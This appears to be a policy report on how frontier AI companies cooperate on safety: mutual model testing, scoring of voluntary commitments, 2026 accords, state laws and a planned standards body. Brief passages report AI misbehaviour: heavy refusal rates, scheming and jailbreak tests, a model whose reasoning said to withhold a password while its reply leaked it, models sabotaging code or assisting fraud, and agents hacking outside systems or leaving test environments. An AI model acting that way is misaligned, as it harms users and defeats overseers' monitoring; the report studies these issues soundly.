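OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed much more about their cooperation in the summer of 2025. In June and July, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, as heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reports, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

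OpenAI (2025) compared the Claude models with its own in four areas:

| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini overall |
| Avoiding false statements | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more things up |
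| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

The details are often more informative than the rankings. In one test, OpenAI gave Opus 4 a secret password and then asked it to repeat all its instructions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified this as a trick and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but its actual reply revealed the password. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had passed, so the failure also matters to people who hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

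Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and in some simulated cases gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company published faults in the other's models, and OpenAI also reported tests on which Anthropic's models did better than its own.

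The results are not a fair comparison of the two companies' models. Each company used its own tests and knew its own models better than the other's. For some tests, OpenAI's staff had searched for conversations that defeated particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude, so they may have missed different weaknesses in the Claude models. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had made mistakes. After accounting for them, it found that the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one of the jailbreak tests. The tests were deliberately harder than ordinary use, and OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

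The effects of the exercise are unclear. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely confirmed its existing research priorities, and that some of the scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were new to it. It also pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had released that model in early August, before either company published its results, so the exercise may have contributed little to those improvements. Neither company is publicly known to have delayed a release because of what the other found.

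Commercial rivalry soon disrupted this cooperation. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine. A competitor with access to test a model for safety can also study the product, so a lasting arrangement would need clear rules for both uses.

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had nearly agreed on further tests. Neither appears to have published results from a second round by early December. A new round would be most valuable if it included unreleased models, because the developer could still fix them or hold them back. Including them would make agreement harder, though, since each company would get an early look at the other's next product.

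Companies can examine rivals' released models without such a deal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. Studies like this are easier to repeat than mutual tests because they don't need a rival's permission. But because the developer has agreed to nothing in advance, it can more easily dismiss bad results as a competitor's attack.

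### Joint research and joint statements

The best-known joint paper of recent years is the 2025 position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. Researchers from several rival companies wrote it, contributing arguments and a research agenda rather than trade secrets. The paper and its list of signatories are public, and the Forum followed it with a brief on the same subject in January 2026. But researchers can sign a paper without committing their employers to anything, and its supporters later fell out over OpenAI's Astra.

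Work on monitoring also conflicts with the campaign against copying. Outside researchers can check a model's reasoning only if they can see it, but companies usually hide the full reasoning from users, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as a prime target for copiers. A company that wants to share the reasoning with safety researchers but not with competitors has to decide how to tell them apart. Joint rules for giving trusted researchers access would help and would probably be easier to agree on than many other things the companies have discussed.

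The joint statement on cryptography of 5 December 2026 is a different kind of cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated what they said publicly about how serious the problem was and what to do about it, as well as how much to reveal. They did not say whether they had shown each other the weaknesses they had found separately. If one company had announced its discovery alone, the other would have had to choose between silence and a hurried announcement, and either might have given attackers more clues.

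In the statement, both companies also say they are adding safeguards to keep their models, including those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. Anthropic writes that critical systems will move to the newer standards before the rest. Both companies restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This is sensible, but it prevents the public from examining the discoveries or knowing how long the companies took to report them.

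Unlike with the Forum's channel, there is some independent confirmation here. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had called for a faster move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Outsiders will also be able to check whether the companies' public websites and services have switched by mid-2027.

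The statement also served the companies' interests. They used it to defend their practice of testing what models can do in cryptography, and quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She may well be right about cryptography, but a joint warning from two AI companies can also be a way to argue that they should be allowed to continue their work.

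### Older and narrower bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, seven years before the Forum began. It grew to include universities, charities and news organisations, and it publishes guidance on subjects such as synthetic media and the release of large models. Its mixed membership lets it hear from people whom AI affects, which is harder for a group of six developers. But few companies would describe an unfixed flaw to such a large and varied group. The digital-rights organisation Access Now left in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour.

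Companies have achieved more concrete results on narrower problems. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021, and Google, OpenAI and Meta joined its steering committee in 2024. The coalition maintains an open technical standard for attaching a signed record to an image or video. The record can show that an AI system made the file, and anyone with the right software can read it, so outsiders can check which companies use the standard. But people can remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot, so a missing record doesn't show whether AI was used.

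Technology companies have for years exchanged digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, so that each can recognise images another has found. In 2024 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others also promised to keep such material out of their training data and to test whether their models can produce it. These companies had unusually little to argue about, because the material is illegal, almost everyone considers it harmful, and companies lose no legitimate customers by blocking it. People disagree much more about how well a model should be allowed to explain virology or find flaws in software.

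### Which forms are common

Companies cooperate most often by publishing guidance, and members of the Forum also seem to exchange warnings regularly. Researchers fairly often write joint papers. Mutual testing and joint announcements of a dangerous discovery are rare. Only one round of mutual testing, between two companies, has been published. None of the arrangements described here gives a company or a shared body the power to inspect another company against its will or to punish it. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might be the first to do so, depending on the powers they give it.

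The common forms of cooperation require little sacrifice and leave each company in control of its own products. A company that fixes a jailbreak after a rival's warning gets a safer model and loses no customers. It would lose customers if it held back a finished model because a rival's testers had found a serious fault, and there is no public example of a company doing that.

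## Have companies kept the promises they made jointly?

Researchers have checked one set of joint promises in detail, the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. On average, companies could show that they had kept about half of them. All the companies published descriptions of what their models could do, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. There is less evidence about later promises, the newest of which are only weeks old.

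### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At first the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The version signed in September covered any new model more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way to monitor what they did.

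A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found patchy results. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, said most of them were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the companies had promised rewards ("bug bounties") for outsiders who reported faults in their AI systems, but the bounties from Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be considered an early sign of the same ability.

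*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a much more systematic check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' wording, and gave each of the 16 companies one point or none for each indicator. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

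OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The table below also compares the six members of the Frontier Model Forum with the other ten companies, using the individual scores Wang and colleagues published.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% | 100% | 88% |
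| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research the risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-team models (attack them deliberately to find faults) | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | 75% | 10% |
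| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | 44% | 0% |

Model weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who steals them has the model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them. (One of the eleven is Palantir, to which the study's detailed table gives full marks. If the table is right, the average was 23% and ten companies scored zero.)

The top score of 92% is misleading. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points because those companies had nothing to mark. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

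Companies did best on promises to disclose information that helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

### What a point means

In the seventh commitment, on risks to society, the companies promised among other things to empower their "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. To earn this point, a company had to publicly name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

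Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made the teams' assessments part of preparing a launch and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against people who misuse the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft failed, although each had many people working on safety. Inflection passed even though Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

A zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public document. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without saying so publicly. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about themselves, so they could keep the other seven without leaving a public record.

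Companies' silence is easiest to excuse on security, because describing who can access the weights might help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about their practices, so other companies could probably do so safely too. Meta may have scored zero for a different reason, since it let anyone download the weights of its main Llama models and so had less to protect. The low score is good evidence that the public couldn't tell how well companies guarded their models, but much weaker evidence that companies guarded them badly.

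The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, although *The Washington Post* had reported that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week, according to Transformer. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks because they considered it fairer to let companies control their own scores through what they published. As a result, a hurried test can earn the same point as a careful one. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

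Wang and colleagues were stricter about some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce said its bug bounty programme met the commitment to reward outsiders, but it got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had shared information by publishing facts about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting and required something more for information sharing.

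Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before it signed them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what each company did before July 2023 and what it would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already keeps a public page listing its commitments and what it has done about them.

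### Why Forum members scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the others. Membership may have helped them, since the Forum wrote some of its technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Companies could earn a point for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely for membership of this forum. All six members also got a point for sharing information with other companies, but only three of the other ten companies did. Without these two indicators, the gap narrows from 34 points to about 30.

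Selection probably explains most of the rest of the gap. The Forum admits only companies that build frontier models and can show a commitment to safety, so those that join are careful developers. The commitments also suit frontier developers better, because a firm that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few weights to protect and less to red-team. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Apple scored 13% and Nvidia 50%, and both are very large.

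Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September (69% versus 45%). This is nearly the same finding, because six of the seven early signatories were Forum members by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so comparing their conduct before and after that date would be a better test. At the end of 2024 they each scored 67%, while the four founding members averaged 78%. That could mean that members improve with time, or that the founders were more careful from the start.

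### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Ten were American or had also made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Wang and colleagues list the other six as Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu's signature is notable because no Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Four more companies joined the commitments later.

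Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. As written, this is one of the most demanding promises competing AI companies have made together.

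*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) listed frameworks from twelve developers in March 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories and so had kept the part of the promise that is easiest to check, publishing a framework. The list included nothing from the other six signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The count of ten is a little generous because it includes xAI, which had published only a draft. xAI then missed its own deadline for a final version, which came out in August 2025.

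Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to judge, because each sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, as *Time* reported. Co-founder Jared Kaplan said it made little sense for the company alone to be bound while competitors raced ahead.

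The promises the companies made in Seoul left the collective action problem unsolved. They promised to stop at a threshold, but they did not agree on a common one or on what to do if a rival went past it.

The signatories had also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on its safety until some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to *Time*, and Google said it was fulfilling them. Both sides could find support in the text, which requires transparency but doesn't say a report must appear on the day of release.

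### Other scorecards

Some researchers grade companies' general conduct instead of their compliance with a particular promise. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba got D−. No company did better than D on plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI that people can't control.

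Meta's grade is a reason not to give Forum membership too much weight. Wang and colleagues scored Meta well above every non-member, but the institute's panel placed it level with xAI and two Chinese developers that don't belong to the Forum. The panel assessed different things a year later and relied more on judgement, and the institute has a cause to promote. Even so, a company can publish enough to satisfy many of the 2023 indicators without impressing experts with its safety work.

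The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, co-led by Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the companies and indicators also changed, so the fall overstates any real decline. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, although it scored only 53% on the White House commitments and was missing from METR's list. A company can be very open about one subject and say nothing about another, so no single score is a good guide to whether it keeps its promises.

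### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long and sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

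Under the plan Duball describes, each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It should also give its oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside evaluators are to examine the company, and an independent board committee is to review reports on its progress.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

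The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists in full the deadlines that followed in December:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
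| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

These dates are an improvement on 2023. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it publicly accepted. But companies don't have to publish the auditor's findings, and the audit has no deadline for completion. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The last item is the weakest, because a company that aimed to hold a meeting has kept its promise even if no meeting took place.

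Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and verifiable by the public. The accord is more precise than its predecessor because it sets dates, but it doesn't specify what the controls must include. It doesn't visibly distinguish Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, from companies whose main product is a model. It is hardly easier for the public to verify, because companies only have to announce the plan for technical controls.

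Much depends on how much power the new internal teams get. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to empower its trust and safety teams, one of only five indicators on which Wang and colleagues gave it no point. If the newspaper's account is right, the missing document in this case was a sign of a real weakness.

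The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may put some pressure on the companies. In October it told them to report incidents involving their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has not said what it would do about such a failure, but the companies want contracts and permits from the same government, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with it even without a formal penalty.

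### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The promise of testing is almost impossible to break, because a company that skips a test can say the test wasn't appropriate.

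The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises conferences, drafted the Dumfries House Principles. The principles call for human control and for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and they also cover fairness, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
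|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Who signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
| Who did not | Amazon, Microsoft, all Chinese developers | The US, China, Google, Meta | LaCasse does not name Amazon, Meta or xAI among the signatories |
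| What outsiders can check | Whether a company has an auditor and has announced its plan | Whether companies allow outside tests, but not whether they should have | Very little, because the principles are so general |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None reported |
| Penalty | None announced | None reported | None reported |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three agreements. This may show that they are unusually willing to cooperate, but they also had the most damage to repair after the summer's incidents. Google and Microsoft each signed two. Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, so neither agreement covers all the large American developers. Even if every signatory kept every promise, a company could still gain an advantage by not signing the agreement that would burden it most.

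The accord is the easiest of the three to check. In February 2027, a researcher could apply the 2023 study's method to it with five simple indicators, one for each item on the task force's list. To check the Dumfries House Principles, someone would first have to decide what a company must do to be "honest by design", and companies would probably disagree.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

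Enforcing a company's promise requires wording specific enough to make a violation clear, a way for outsiders to discover violations, and a penalty for them. Legislators can supply all three, and two US states have done so for the main promise from Seoul.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about whether they comply, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Each company still writes its own framework, so the law doesn't require strict thresholds, but a company can no longer ignore the ones it has chosen.

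In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that the safeguards applied only to models that had strong hacking skills and could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. California's attorney general can take this question to court, whereas under the Seoul commitments it would have been an argument about good faith.

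New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the Act covers. A company that expected to gain far more from an early release could choose to pay the fine. Having to disclose an incident that customers and investors would otherwise not hear about may deter it more.

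Federal law offers less. Trump opposes new AI legislation, and the accord contains only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", as Basu notes. Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can still act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that falsely claimed to have kept a safety promise. But Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, according to Duball.

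A pledge can also gain legal force through lawsuits. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it may consider what careful companies in the same industry do. If six leading developers have publicly agreed that a company should have an outside auditor, someone harmed by a developer without one has a better argument that it was negligent. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Lawsuits are slow, however, and work only after someone has been harmed.

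The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can show that they meet these duties by signing and following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

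## Could the industry police itself through a standards body?

An industry can police itself when companies lose more by breaking its rules than by following them. This is true of American stockbrokers and nuclear operators, and a government regulator backs each group's industry body. American chemical companies ran a programme without penalties, and its members polluted more than comparable companies that stayed out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Judging by what is public about its design, it lacks most of what makes brokers and nuclear operators comply.

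### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body in an essay on 14 July 2026. His model was FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. He had discussed the proposal with the White House, European officials and competing developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

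At first, developers would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That is longer than OpenAI reportedly gave testers for o3, but much shorter than it gave them for GPT-4. The body would write tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would take part, and federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests, according to 葉's *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (2026). Hassabis expected the industry to pay most of the costs, because skilled testers and large-scale testing are expensive. If the tests revealed a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

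Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of the other two companies' leaders, all of which gave governments a role. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum under American leadership, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets as leverage. The body Hassabis proposed would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become a condition for selling a model.

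Hassabis told Axios that the administration's response had been "very positive" and that he hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. A week after the essay, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that momentum seemed to be building.

The White House then drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but never issued it. Stan reports that the draft lacked enough support inside the administration. According to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, it stalled because two chief executives, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, opposed it. These accounts are compatible, since officials may have withdrawn their support because the two men objected. Both had commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing each other, and Meta might have had to meet standards its competitors had shaped. They may also have sincerely thought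 the body unnecessary. Huang said in September that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported.

After the order stalled, the White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three were already talking before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to slow down. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

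Much of what people now repeat about SAFA comes from that one article and its unnamed sources:

| What is known | Who said it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body | OpenAI, on the record |
| The idea comes from Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA | OpenAI, on the record |
| The name, the planned launch date and the lack of government oversight | Unnamed people, to The Information |
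| SAFA's tasks and the candidates to lead it | Unnamed people, to The Information |
| Why the executive order stalled | Unnamed people, to The Information |

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of 5 December, they do not appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules. The detailed reports are more than two months old, and the plan may have changed since, especially because the White House accord of 29 September partly overlaps with it.

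The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). 李 lists other candidates for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, but says the companies had not yet contacted all of them. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know a great deal about testing models, but Christiano's board seat would be awkward because SAFA would have to judge OpenAI.

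### What SAFA would do

The reports describe four tasks:

- Support tests by outsiders before a company releases a model.
- Write rules for reporting safety and security incidents.
- Turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices.
- Set qualifications for the people and firms that audit models and developers.

The third task could fix a weakness in the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose the level of risk at which it would stop. SAFA could set a common level. It could also decide how long outsiders get to test a model, or what counts as an adequate bug bounty. This task is probably harder than it sounds, because the companies would have to agree on details that they have so far avoided.

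Certifying auditors is urgent because the companies that signed the White House accord are to hire theirs by the end of December. Unless SAFA starts very soon, they will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what an AI auditor must know or how independent one must be. The companies may later resist rules that would disqualify the firms they have hired.

Incident rules would overlap with the state laws on reporting critical incidents. SAFA could add most by covering near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage. Requiring SAFA's members to share these would go further than the voluntary sharing the Frontier Model Forum favours.

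The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA would test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. According to 李, some members doubt that CAISI has enough resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its tests. Two testers could catch more faults than one, but a company could delay both by arguing about which is responsible, or publicise the more favourable result. It would be sensible for SAFA to leave tests that need classified knowledge to CAISI and concentrate on whether models deceive people or escape control.

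Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need an evaluation. The working group doesn't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Starting with the most capable models makes some sense, but the best open-weight models are not far behind, and a long exemption would leave out releases that nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

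Stan found no description of SAFA's powers of enforcement. This is the most important gap, and other industries' experience shows why.

### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses the people who work there, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

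FINRA's authority comes from federal law. The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations that register with the SEC and discipline their own members. Federal law now requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA, so a broker who dislikes its rules can't resign and keep trading.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm usually has to close. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Brokers who want to stay in business pay anyway, because FINRA can exclude them if they don't.

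The SEC supervises all this. It approves most of FINRA's new rules, hears appeals from the people FINRA punishes and can impose rules of its own. This protects the public if FINRA is too lenient and brokers if it is unfair. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably couldn't use such power without government review. If Congress ever gave SAFA the power to keep models off the market, it would probably have to have an agency supervise SAFA too.

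Even with legal backing, FINRA failed to catch two enormous frauds, by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, before they collapsed. A review that FINRA's board commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had missed several opportunities, including explicit warnings about Stanford. Madoff had once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and he ran his fraud largely through a business outside FINRA's jurisdiction. SAFA would face both problems, because its founders would be the companies it examines, and a developer may do its riskiest work on models it never releases.

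The companies plan to copy FINRA's tasks and its industry funding. They can't copy its rule that brokers must be members to trade, because only a legislature can make membership compulsory. A developer that left SAFA would therefore lose only a certificate. The companies have also given up on federal supervision for now.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

An information technology executive whom 葉 quotes considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) a better precedent than FINRA. American nuclear companies founded INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

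About every two years, a team spends around two weeks at each plant. It includes experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize a neglected pump or a careless shift handover from their own work. The team watches operators, interviews employees, examines maintenance and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. It then discusses the problems with the plant's managers, who must say how they will fix them. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

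The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant, and it keeps its plant grades from the public. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, explains why companies comply anyway. One reason is peer pressure. INPO presents the grades at an annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose business he is endangering.

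Companies also have financial reasons. Federal rules require operators to insure their plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. If an accident is very costly, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other reactors to help pay the victims. The maximum is currently more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct interest in how well its competitors maintain their plants.

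INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little success. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after discovering that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leaders a severe criticism of how they ran the company, and the chairman and the president left within months.

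American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and companies earn more from reactors that keep running. Inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

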